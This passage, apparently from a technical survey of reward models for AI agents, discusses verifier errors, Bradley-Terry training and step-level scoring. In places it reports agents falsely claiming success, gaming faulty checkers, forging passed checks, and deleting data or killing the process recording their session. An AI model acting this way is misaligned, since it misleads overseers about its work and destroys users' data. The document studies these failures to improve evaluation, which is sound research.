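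Advani sorted the failures by the agent's closing message. One set of text patterns matched claims of completion, such as "successfully" or a stated refund. Another matched admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A run counted as a **false success** if only the first set matched, and as an honest failure if only the second did. There were 616 false successes (36%), 753 honest failures (44%) and 361 ambiguous cases (21%). A manual check of 200 runs agreed with these labels 91.5% of the time.

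The patterns do not check the agent's claim against the database, so in some false successes the agent may have done what it said, but the run failed on another point. In Anthropic's airline example, Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights. A truthful message that it had changed the flights would count as a false success.

A second data set does not rely on wording. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, some agents record either "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. These runs used only two agent designs and older LLMs such as GPT-4o.

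On tau2-bench, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state. Advani suggests that independent checking may suppress false claims, but telecom is the only domain that allows it, so other explanations are possible.

These rates are shares of failed runs, and most runs succeeded. The airline tasks had 1,404 successes and about 177 false successes. If every successful run also ended with a claim of completion, about 11% of claimed successes would be false.

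Advani had five LLMs try to distinguish false successes from real ones, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.64, not far above guessing. Giving that judge the full task specification made little difference. The judges tended to give more credit to traces that ended in confident language, so their labels can repeat the agent's own error. A simple classifier based on word counts, trained on runs with known outcomes, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks.

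### Random and systematic errors

The effect of a given number of wrong labels depends on whether they follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if its probability also depends on the task and the output's content.

Let *q*(*x*, *h*) be the probability that a trace is valid, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate. The share of such traces labelled as successes is then

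*P*(success label | *x*, *h*) = α + (1 − α − β) *q*(*x*, *h*).

If the errors are random, the error rates α and β are the same for every trace. As long as they add up to less than 1, a trace that is more likely to be valid is also more likely to have a success label, so a reward model with enough data can still learn to rank traces correctly. The noise shrinks the gap between valid and invalid traces by a factor of 1 − α − β, so the model needs roughly 1/(1 − α − β)² times as many labels to detect it. If both rates are 20%, it needs about 2.8 times as many.

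If the errors are systematic, α and β change from trace to trace and the order can reverse. Suppose the task is to book a refundable flight, and the program that labels the traces ignores the fare rules. It labels all the non-refundable bookings as successes but only 90% of the refundable ones, because it sometimes misreads their longer confirmation page. A reward model might not pick up the difference from a few dozen traces, but with a million it will reliably score the non-refundable bookings higher.

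The *Veritas* audit found both kinds of error in one LLM judge used to grade the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas. On 72 of 500 tasks, the judge changed its verdict when given identical input. Grading each answer several times and taking the majority verdict would reduce these flips. On 47 tasks, the judge failed a correct answer because it was worded differently, and repeated grading won't fix that if the judge rejects the wording every time.

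Egashira and colleagues tested how such errors affect training. They trained two small LLMs to add and subtract decimals, using a checker with deliberate faults. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The same happened when the checker rejected correct answers written in a certain format, because the LLM learned to avoid that format.

Systematic false positives did more damage. When the checker passed nearly correct answers, or any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below its normal value. When it passed any answer containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the LLM learned to write code followed by a made-up result. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict whether accuracy would level off or collapse, and it could collapse even when false positives were very rare at first.

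This seems to conflict with the SWE-Gym study, where adding tests to catch false positives made no measurable difference. One likely reason is that the agent there did not learn to exploit false positives. On tasks that had them, the extra tests rejected about 19% of the passing patches throughout training. The arithmetic LLM, by contrast, needed only one easily learned habit to pass every time.

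A reward model trained on a fixed set of traces can learn a faulty rule of this kind only if the traces contain examples of it. A larger set labeled by the same checker is more likely to contain such examples.

### Side effects that a pass can hide

Two runs get the same success label even if one also changed something it wasn't asked to change. Program specifications separate the postcondition (the requested change happened) from the frame condition (nothing else changed). *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests whether two final-state checkers enforce the frame condition.

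One AppWorld task is to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two, and the run still passed. The checker matched requests to people but didn't count the requests, and adding a count fixed the problem. In WorkArena, which uses office web forms, Abrich filled in an extra field in 36 runs. When the checker ran once after submission, it passed all 36.

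Abrich designed these edits after reading the checkers' code, so they show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make errors that the checkers miss. Agents do repeat actions, though. In AppWorld's own tests, 29 failed runs sent the same payment request twice. An agent booking a flight could similarly buy two tickets, and a checker would miss this unless it counted the reservations.

Rahman and colleagues looked for more serious harm in 2,518 runs on software, terminal and biology tasks. A keyword scan picked out possible unsafe actions, and an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then used the whole trace to assess whether each action was necessary, whether it was reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk. The judge flagged 65 unsafe actions across failed and successful runs. All were unnecessary, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent did not acknowledge the risk. The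 most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

Keyword matching alone would have missed 77% of these actions. Human annotators, who had labelled individual steps for a separate purpose, marked 54% of the actions as correct.

Some of the harm occurred in runs that passed. One agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Another killed the process recording its session. The researchers' two LLM judges disagreed on how many solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, with counts ranging from 3 to 14. Even 14 is under 1% of all the runs, but a planner that chooses among many runs for many users would encounter such cases regularly.

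Rahman and colleagues also found agents that faked results by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passed check. They did this most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check. A faked result is a clear false positive, unlike a correct result with a harmful side effect.

Successful runs may break procedure much more often than they destroy data. Advani cites a 2026 analysis of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, in which Cao, Driouich and Thomas found that 27–78% of successful runs violated procedure, for instance by skipping a required policy check. That analysis also relied partly on LLM judges.

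### Luck and cost

An agent asked to buy a refundable ticket can succeed by luck if it buys the first fare it sees without opening the fare rules. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to identify lucky passes among 1,136 successful coding runs. They compared each run with other successful runs on the same task and looked for signs of poor work, such as blind retries or missing checks. They classed 10.7% of the runs as "Lucky Passes", and the rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the LLM. The classification depends on a cutoff score and on resemblance to other solutions, so it may count some unusual but sound runs as lucky.

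Luck can average out over many runs, like random error. If half of the careless bookings turn out to be refundable, a reward model that sees enough of them can learn that careless booking succeeds half the time. The training data must include the unlucky runs too, because keeping only the successes removes the evidence that careless booking is risky.

Pass-or-fail labels do not record how much work a run took, so averaging over many runs cannot recover it. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful coding runs often contain repeated file inspections, redundant commands and edits the agent later discards. Its method for selecting training steps subtracts points for long or repetitive actions.

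Pass-or-fail labels cannot rank one success above another, so they produce no training pairs for a reward model that favor an efficient success over a wasteful one, or a harmless success over one that deleted someone's files. Graded scores, like those behind Plan-RewardBench, allow such pairs if the judges check for waste and damage.

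## Training a score for whole traces

A reward model usually starts as an LLM or a vision-language model, which also accepts images. Such a model converts its input into a long list of numbers and uses the list to predict the next word. For ARMAP, Chen and colleagues added a layer that turns the list into a single number, the score. The score is meaningless until training on preference pairs adjusts the model's parameters.

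### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual training formula goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a method for ranking things from paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each trace a positive strength, exp(*R*), where *R* is the trace's score. The chance that trace *A* is preferred to trace *B* on task *x* is *A*'s share of their combined strength:

*P*(*A* preferred to *B*) = exp(*R*(*x*, *A*)) / [exp(*R*(*x*, *A*)) + exp(*R*(*x*, *B*))].

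Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*R*(*x*, *A*)) leaves a formula that depends only on the gap between the scores, *d* = *R*(*x*, *A*) − *R*(*x*, *B*):

*P*(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)) = σ(*d*).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as *A*'s score rises further above the other.

As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the loss follows from asking which parameters make the recorded preferences most probable. The probability of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities of its pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

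*L*(θ) = −Σᵢ log σ(*R*(*xᵢ*, *hᵢ*⁺) − *R*(*xᵢ*, *hᵢ*⁻)).

Here θ is the model's parameters, *i* indexes the pairs, and *hᵢ*⁺ and *hᵢ*⁻ are the preferred and rejected traces for task *xᵢ*.

Suppose the reward model scores the refundable $391 booking at 2.0 and the non-refundable $362 booking at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model gives the $391 booking a 0.82 chance of being the preferred one. If the label marks that booking as preferred, the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. If someone reversed the label, the loss is −log 0.18 = 1.70. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged.

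Score gaps also add up. If a third booking scores 1.5 below the $362 one, the model gives the $391 booking a 95% chance of being preferred to it, even if nobody compared the two. This lets a reward model rank many traces from a few comparisons. It also means the model can't represent circular preferences, which people sometimes have.

### What one update does

Training repeatedly takes some pairs and moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers their loss. For one pair, with *d* now the preferred trace's score minus the rejected one's, the change is

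Δθ = η (1 − σ(*d*)) ∇*d*,

where η is a small step size and ∇*d* is the gradient of *d*, the direction in parameter space that widens the gap fastest. The update raises the preferred trace's score relative to the other's, and the factor 1 − σ(*d*) sets how hard it pushes. In the example, the factor is 0.18 with the correct label. With the reversed label it is 0.82, and the push goes the wrong way. A pair that the model already orders correctly by 5 points has a factor of 0.007 and hardly matters any more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining.

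The hardest pairs may nevertheless get too little attention, because the update also depends on the size of ∇*d*. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out what determines that size. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the lists of numbers to which the model has reduced the two texts, the update to the final layer is proportional to

(1 − σ(*d*)) · ‖*z*⁺ − *z*⁻‖,

where the second factor is the distance between the lists. Two texts that look almost alike to the model therefore produce a weak update, even when the model ranks them the wrong way round.

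Xie and colleagues found this pattern in RewardBench, a collection of paired chatbot answers. The answers were closest together in its reasoning pairs, where a single mistake may separate them, and these pairs produced the weakest updates. Giving close pairs more weight and distant ones less improved the trained models' results on the reasoning pairs by more than 5% in some settings. The researchers didn't test agent traces, but the same problem seems likely there because a hard negative is by design a near copy of a success.

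### What pairs leave undetermined

Training on pairs fixes no absolute level, since the task's own term cancels. A bit of algebra shows what it does fix. Suppose that developers pair up an agent's runs, keep the pairs with one success and one failure, and let *q* be the chance that a given trace is labelled a success. In a pair that they keep, the chance that *A* is the success is

*q*_A(1 − *q*_B) / [*q*_A(1 − *q*_B) + *q*_B(1 − *q*_A)].

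This equals σ(*d*) if each trace's score is its log-odds of success, log(*q* / (1 − *q*)), plus any constant for the task. Two traces with 90% and 67% chances of success should have scores 1.5 apart, but so should two traces with chances of 10% and 2.4%, so the pairs cannot distinguish these situations.

Best-of-N compares candidates for one task, so it needs only their relative scores. A planner needs scores with a meaningful absolute level if it must decide whether even the best candidate is good enough to accept, or which of several tasks deserves more attempts. One of the planners that Chen and colleagues tested keeps retrying a task until a run's score passes a threshold, which they set separately for different tasks and models.

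### Pass-or-fail training

Developers who want scores with an absolute meaning can train on single traces instead. The model's predicted probability of success is *p* = σ(*R*(*x*, *h*)), and the loss is −log *p* for a success and −log(1 − *p*) for a failure. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 now mean predicted chances of success of 88% and 62%, and adding 10 to both scores would raise both chances to nearly 100%.

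These probabilities are reliable only if the mix of successes and failures is the same as in the training data. If developers train on equal numbers of each but the agent succeeds one time in ten, the model will overestimate the agent's chance of success. Pass-or-fail training can also use tasks on which every run succeeded or every run failed, which yield no pairs. However, it lets the model lower its loss just by recognising easy tasks, a shortcut that pairing removes.

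Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in ScienceWorld. The table shows average scores on familiar kinds of task when a reward model picked the best of up to ten runs, along with the score of a single run.

| Agent | One run | Chosen by pass-or-fail score | Chosen by pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 53.9 | 47.2 | 57.3 |
| Llama 8B | 24.5 | 27.5 | 35.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 19.1 | 24.5 |
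| Phi 3.8B | 10.0 | 17.7 | 20.0 |

Pairwise training did better than pass-or-fail training with every agent. For the strongest agent, choosing by the pass-or-fail score was worse than not choosing at all. ARMAP's data contain one success and one failure for each task, so the task description alone can't be used to predict the label, and task difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues think comparisons capture finer differences. These results come from one benchmark with synthetic pairs, though, and single labelled traces worked fairly well for Shum and colleagues on real coding runs.

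### Ties

Two refundable bookings at the same price may be equally good, but the Bradley-Terry model gives only the chance that one or the other is preferred. Developers can drop such pairs or give them a target of one half. The loss for a tie is then

−½ log σ(*d*) − ½ log σ(−*d*).

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. For scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the loss is 0.95, and the update moves the scores closer together.

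In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) used this target when people answered "same" and left out pairs marked "can't tell". The distinction makes sense because someone who can't tell has not judged the traces equal.

Training on ties can help a reward model ignore irrelevant differences between traces. If two valid bookings differ only in the search phrase, labeling them a tie discourages the model from scoring one phrase above the other, which may matter when a planner later compares many near-equal candidates. But labeling every pair of successful traces a tie would also train the model to ignore harmful side effects, which pass-or-fail labels don't record.

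### Writing a critique before the verdict

The reward models described so far produce a score directly. Others first write an analysis of the trace, then give a verdict in words. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained such a model to judge coding runs. They started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model and a public collection of 258,000 runs, all produced by one LLM, Qwen3-Coder, and labelled by software tests.

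They discarded runs that were very long or had no patch, and set aside a random 20% of the issues, with all their runs, for testing. Training on the rest had two stages:

1. **Imitation.** For each issue with both outcomes, GPT-5.5 compared one success with one failure and explained what had led to each result. Hu and Chong rewrote these explanations as critiques of single runs and trained Qwen3 to reproduce them, followed by the verdict. This stage used 10,390 runs, about 9% of the training data.
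2. **Reinforcement learning.** On the remaining runs, the model wrote its own critiques. It earned +1 if its verdict matched the tests and −1 otherwise, whatever the critique said.

The test set had 43,445 runs.

| Model | Accuracy | Successes approved | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After imitation | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

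Accuracy alone is misleading here because two-thirds of the test runs were successes. Approving every run would have scored 66%, the same as the model after imitation. Imitation mainly improved the model's ability to catch failures; it had caught almost none before. The final model scores 12 points higher than approving every run would, but it still approves more than a third of the failures. On runs from R2E-Gym, one of the three task sources, its accuracy was 62%, below the 68% that approving every run would have scored.

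It isn't clear how much the critiques contribute, because Hu and Chong did not train a version without them. They also did not compare the model with an ordinary scorer or use it to choose between runs. They haven't yet checked whether the critiques are sound, and the reward does not penalize a wrong critique that leads to the right verdict. The test runs came from the same agent as the training runs, and any errors in the software tests' results carry over to the labels.

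Yes-or-no verdicts also produce ties. If the model approves five of eight patches, the planner needs another way to choose among the five, such as collecting several verdicts on each patch and counting the approvals.

### Learning from failed robot runs

In robotics, task progress is a natural absolute score. In a successful demonstration of *T* video frames, developers can label frame *t* with progress *t*/*T*. They can't label a failed run this way, because the robot may pick up a cup, drop it and start again. Developers of general-purpose robot reward models have therefore made little use of failures.

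Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues found a use for them in *Robometer* (2026). They gathered about a million traces from 21 kinds of robot, plus some videos of people. Around 140,000 of the traces came from collections that include failures. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with two main objectives. One is to predict progress at each frame. The other is to watch two videos and predict which of them better carries out an instruction. (A third, smaller objective is to detect when the task is complete.)

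The comparison objective needs only an order, so failed runs can take part in it, and the researchers skip the progress objective for failures without a progress label. They make pairs in three ways:

- They pair a success with a failure, or a better attempt with a worse one, on the same instruction.
- They pair videos of two different tasks and pick one task's instruction, which makes the other video the worse one.
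- They play part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

Every video is cut to eight frames, which prevents the model from judging by length. Pairwise comparisons also made it possible to use some collections of successful runs in which the recording stopped at unpredictable times after the task was done, which would have made *t*/*T* wrong.

Liang and colleagues tested what each part contributed by training versions without it and evaluating them on new scenes at three institutions. "Progress" in the table is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. "Ranking" is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model puts failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. "Gap" is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

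| Training | Progress | Ranking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Same, but with the Bradley-Terry loss | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The scores of the model trained only on progress labels tracked progress in successful runs almost perfectly, but the model scored failures nearly as high. Training on comparisons corrected much of this problem even without real failures, because the researchers could make artificial ones. Adding real failures helped further. In a smaller experiment in simulation, adding 1,929 failed runs to 1,709 successful ones raised the ranking score from 0.74 to 0.92.

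The last row points to a weakness in the standard loss. Under Bradley-Terry, the model scores each video separately, and only the loss compares the two scores. Robometer's usual method puts both videos into one input, so the model can compare them directly. But this produces a choice between two videos, not a score for each, so comparing all pairs among eight candidates takes 28 judgments. To score a single video, Robometer uses its progress prediction, which the comparisons improved because both objectives train the same network.

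Robometer's better scores also improved learning on a real robot arm. The arm practised putting a bowl on a table, and its success rate rose from 20% to 85% when Robometer supplied the reward. It reached 55% with the strongest rival reward model. Each rate comes from 20 trials. Liang and colleagues caution that Robometer may miss rare kinds of failure and can't detect grip or contact forces until they have a visible effect.

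### What a preference measures

When a program labels the traces, "better" means whatever the program checks. When people choose, developers have to assume something about how they choose. The 2017 experiments with simulated robots assumed that each step of a clip has a reward *r*, and that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum:

*P*(clip 1 preferred) = σ(Σ*r*₁ − Σ*r*₂).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the sum of rewards, called the **partial return**, as the score.

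Knox and colleagues argue that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by **regret**, the amount of reward that a clip's decisions gave away. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the most reward that an agent can expect to collect from situation *s* onwards. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = *V*\*(start) − [Σ*r* + *V*\*(end)],

and people tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

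The two models make different predictions for this pair of clips, based on an example from Knox and colleagues. A delivery van loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its destination. In clip 1 it drives two steps towards the destination, and in clip 2 it drives two steps away. The partial return is −2 in both clips, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for clip 1 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for clip 2, so the regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour clip 1. The models can also predict opposite preferences. If one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall that has lost no points yet, and another shows a car that has lost some points by escaping a crash with a scrape, the partial-return model predicts a preference for the first clip, while the regret model predicts a preference for the second.

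The models agree on two complete runs that start from the same point and have predictable results, but they can disagree again when luck affects the results. Suppose a valid booking earns 1 point, and an agent succeeds 90% of the time if it reads the fare rules and 50% of the time if it buys blindly. A blind purchase that happens to be refundable has a return of 1 and a regret of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A careful purchase that fails through bad luck has a return of 0 and no regret. A success label always reflects the outcome, so it ranks the blind purchase higher. Someone who judges outcomes will usually do the same, but someone who judges decisions will usually prefer the careful purchase.

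Knox and colleagues tested whether partial return or regret describes people's preferences better. They taught 50 people the rules of a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences between short clips. Regret predicted the choices better, though still far from perfectly. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Reward functions trained on the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from, but both models did well when there were many.

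Partial return has another weakness because preferences don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding 2 points to every step leaves all the preferences unchanged. But the van would then gain 1 point per step instead of losing 1, so it would do best by never arriving. A single score for a whole trace, as in ARMAP, avoids this because there are no step rewards to add up.

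*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why training on the partial-return assumption has worked so well, even if people judge by regret. If they do, the learned number for each step estimates how much worse the action was than the best one available. An agent that maximises the exact version of this number still behaves optimally, even though its developers mistake the number for a reward. Errors in the estimate can prevent this, for example by letting the agent gain points by going round in circles.

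Developers can also influence how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a later version of the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, training some participants to compare clips by partial return and others by regret. Each group's choices moved towards the model it had learned. When the participants moved to a different game, only the partial-return training still had a measurable effect, perhaps because working out regret is tiring. Changing only the question's wording sometimes shifted choices too. Anyone who asks people to compare agent traces should therefore tell them whether a lucky booking counts as a good one.

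## Scoring single steps and unfinished traces

A reward model for whole traces can score a run only after it ends, for example after the agent has already paid for a booking. A **process reward model** scores single steps or unfinished traces, so a planner can use it to compare next actions or to abandon a bad run early. To train one, developers need a score for each step, but a success or failure label covers only the whole run.

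### Copying the final label to every step

The simplest workaround is to give every step the label of its run. Suppose an agent searches for flights, opens the fare rules, selects the refundable fare and then misspells the passenger's name. The booking fails, so the three good steps count as bad. In another run, the agent selects the non-refundable fare, notices the mistake at checkout and goes back to fix it. That booking succeeds, so the wrong selection counts as good.

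Copying a run's failure label to every step mislabels many steps when the run is long. The software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied average 28 steps. In their training data, the 259 software runs with a mistake contain 737 wrong steps, or about three each, so the failure label would be wrong for about 25 steps of a typical run. Copying success labels would mark some wrong steps as correct, because 343 of the 2,518 runs solved the task despite a marked mistake.

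Reinforcement learning often has the same weakness. *My FAULT* (2026) explains that GRPO, the standard method of comparing several attempts at a task, gives every step of a run the same credit. A refinement called GiGPO compares attempts that pass through the same situation, but it still penalises a failed run at every point that a successful run also reached.

These errors can average out if the same step occurs in enough runs, but in long agent runs, most situations occur only once.

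### Running the agent on from a step

Developers can get a steadier estimate by returning the agent to the same point many times, letting it finish each time, and counting the successes. This is called Monte Carlo estimation. If *M* of *N* runs succeed, the score is *M*/*N*, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes. The table gives made-up counts for the failed booking above.

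| Point in the run | Successes in 8 continued runs | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has listed the fares | 3 | 0.375 | |
| It has opened the fare rules | 6 | 0.75 | +0.375 |
| It has selected the $391 fare | 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| It has misspelled the name | 1 | 0.125 | −0.75 |

The scores rise until the agent misspells the name. One of the last eight runs still succeeds because the agent spots the error on the review page. With so few runs, small differences between scores could easily be chance. The standard error of a score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which is 0.15 for *p* = 0.75 and *N* = 8, more than the rise from 0.75 to 0.875.

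The method also takes many runs. Continuing a 30-step trace eight times from each step takes 240. A binary search needs fewer because it tests the middle of the trace first, then moves to the later half if the agent can still succeed from there, or to the earlier half if it can't. That takes about five tests, or 40 runs, but it assumes that the trace goes wrong at one point and stays wrong. Both methods require developers to restore the environment to its state at each step they test, which isn't possible on a live booking site.

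Many pipelines simplify the count by marking a step as correct if at least one continued run succeeds. This rule is lenient towards mistakes. If an agent recovers from a mistake 20% of the time, eight runs give an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) that the mistake is marked as correct.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with human judgments of steps in mathematical solutions. Between 61% and 67% of the labels were right, depending on which LLM continued the solutions. Having another LLM discount continuations that explicitly corrected the step raised this to 67–69%.

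The label errors also affected how well the reward model selected solutions. When a model trained on the uncorrected labels chose among eight solutions by another LLM, its choices averaged 71.5% on four benchmarks, below the 72.7% that the LLM got with a single answer. With corrected labels and a training method that revises doubtful ones, the average rose to 75.9%. Taking the most common of the eight answers, without a reward model, gave 75.8%.

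Xie, Xu and colleagues hold that a step is correct or incorrect regardless of which model continues from it. *SCAN* (2025) similarly points out that a score trained on continued runs measures the potential of the LLM that continued them. For a planner, that potential may be more useful than correctness, since a mistake that the agent reliably fixes does little harm. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds that agents' actions often have no clear-cut correctness. For example, a web agent can press the back button after a wrong click.

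In either case, any errors in the checker that judges the continued runs carry over to the step scores.

### Scoring the change in the success rate

The level of the success rate combines the quality of a step with the quality of the situation before it. In 2024, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed scoring the change instead. If *Q* is the success rate after a step, the progress made by step *t* is

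*A*ₜ = *Q*ₜ − *Q*ₜ₋₁.

Setlur and colleagues give an example in which one step lowers the success rate by 0.05 and a step in another unfinished run raises it by 0.20. If the rates start at 0.60 and 0.30, they end at 0.55 and 0.50. A planner that can keep only one run and compares only current success rates keeps the first, even though it has just got worse. That may be right if the run is nearly over, since 0.55 is still the better chance, but earlier on the other run may have more room to improve. They therefore score steps by *Q* + α*A*, where α sets the weight of progress, and use only the success rate to choose among finished solutions.

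The changes in success rate along a run add up to its outcome (1 or 0) minus the success rate at the start, so they divide the credit for the outcome among the steps. Treating these changes as credit assumes that actions have predictable results. If the $391 fare sells out while the agent reads the rules, the success rate drops even though the agent did nothing wrong.

Setlur and colleagues also argue that the LLM used to measure progress, which they call the prover, should differ from the one the score is meant to help. A very weak prover fails wherever it starts and a very strong one succeeds wherever it starts, so a single step changes the success rate of either very little. Suppose a step raises an agent's success rate from 10% to 30%. If the prover is the same agent with four tries, and one success is enough, its rate rises from 34% to 76%, which makes the step stand out more. With 32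 tries, the rate rises only from 97% to nearly 100%.

In their search experiments on mathematics problems, four tries worked best. For their largest LLM, which had 27 billion parameters, a prover with 9 billion worked better than the one with 27 billion. Search with progress scores was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome-trained reward model. When they rewarded LLMs during training for the level of success under a strong prover, the LLMs learned to rephrase the question over and over, because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

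Xi and colleagues applied the idea to agents. They argue that scoring only the level can discourage necessary detours, such as leaving the page with the comment box to log in before posting. Their reward model therefore learns both the level and the change. Their training method avoids most of the continued runs by setting each step's target to a blend of the model's own current scores for later steps and the final outcome. They used the reward model to guide a small agent through WebShop by repeatedly extending several unfinished runs and keeping the best eight. The agent scored 76.0, compared with 57.0 under an outcome-trained reward model and 54.5 under one trained on the level alone.

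*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* derives a progress score by comparing an agent trained with reinforcement learning to a reference model. It shows that the pair implicitly defines this score even when actions have unpredictable results. Developers already have both models, so the score requires no extra training.

Counting successes gives no information when every run fails. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) examines groups of eight household runs that all failed, using a separate model to estimate the probability that each step made progress. Steps that went somewhere new, or that opened or handled an object, made up a fifth of all steps but nearly all of the top-scoring tenth. Scoring these steps highly is sensible early in training, but an agent can open every cupboard in the kitchen without getting closer to its goal.

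### Marking the first mistake

People can judge steps directly, without continued runs. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake if it meets three conditions:

- The agent commits to a decision that changes something, rather than just reading.
- The decision is wrong on the evidence that the agent had at the time.
- It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Under this definition, a blind purchase that turns out to be refundable is not a mistake, because it doesn't lead away from the goal. A run can contain a mistake and still succeed if a later step makes up for it.

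Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed on which step it was with a kappa of 0.73, slightly below their agreement on whether the run contained a mistake. Annotators of the science runs could see suggestions from an LLM as they worked. They were told to check every step themselves, but the suggestions may have raised the agreement.

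Focusing on first mistakes makes sense because mistakes tend to cause more mistakes. In software tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Yet the last step looked correct in more than four-fifths of the failed runs on these tasks, so a score based on how a run ends would miss the problem.

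The method doesn't fit every failure. About 43% of the failed runs (588) went wrong gradually, with no single decisive mistake. A reward model trained only on marked mistakes would learn nothing from these runs about what to avoid.

### Can current models find the mistake?

Rahman and colleagues selected 1,423 of these runs, containing 44,341 steps in total, for a benchmark called TRAVERSE. They asked six leading LLMs to find the first mistake in each failed run. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each LLM named exactly the right step, with the percentage within three steps in brackets.

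| Judge | Software | Terminal | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 (46) | 30 (53) | 58 (82) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 (31) | 32 (54) | 50 (82) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 (17) | 25 (42) | 39 (76) |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 (49) | 32 (54) | 63 (79) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 (31) | 28 (47) | 37 (84) |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19 (32) | 23 (40) | 53 (84) |

In both the software and the terminal runs, every judge found the exact step less than a third of the time. The judges did better on the science runs, probably because those are much shorter, with about 12 steps in a failed run. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to check an LLM's step labels before using them.

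*AgentProcessBench* (2026), a dataset of human-labelled steps from tool-using agents, adds a neutral label for exploratory steps that neither help nor harm. LLM judges had trouble distinguishing neutral steps from mistakes and too often marked steps as correct. Weaker agents sometimes had a higher share of correct steps than stronger ones because they gave up before making more mistakes. A planner that ranked runs by their share of correct steps would favour runs that gave up early.

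### How Scout learned to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues then trained a small reward model, Scout, to mark every step of a run as correct or incorrect. They started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 1,904 labelled software and terminal runs. Like Hu and Chong, they used imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Scout first learned to imitate explanations that Gemini 3 Flash wrote from the human labels, and was then rewarded for verdicts that matched the labels.

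The choice of reward mattered because most steps are correct. Let *R*c be the recall on correct steps, meaning the share of them that Scout marks as correct, and *R*i the recall on incorrect steps, the share that it marks as incorrect. The obvious reward, the average of the two, would give 0.5 to a model that marks every step as correct (*R*c = 1, *R*i = 0), even though it finds no mistakes.

Take a run with 27 correct steps and 3 incorrect ones. A model that is still learning might catch one of the three mistakes and wrongly flag nine correct steps, which gives *R*c = 0.67 and *R*i = 0.33. The average is again 0.5, so the model has no reason to keep trying. If the reward is the product *R*c · *R*i, the attempt earns 0.22, and marking every step as correct earns 0. Marking every step as incorrect also earns 0. (Guessing isn't worthless, though: flagging half the steps at random earns about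 0.25.)

The product has a drawback of its own, which is that it stays at 0 until the model catches at least one mistake. The full reward therefore includes credit for the verdict on the whole run:

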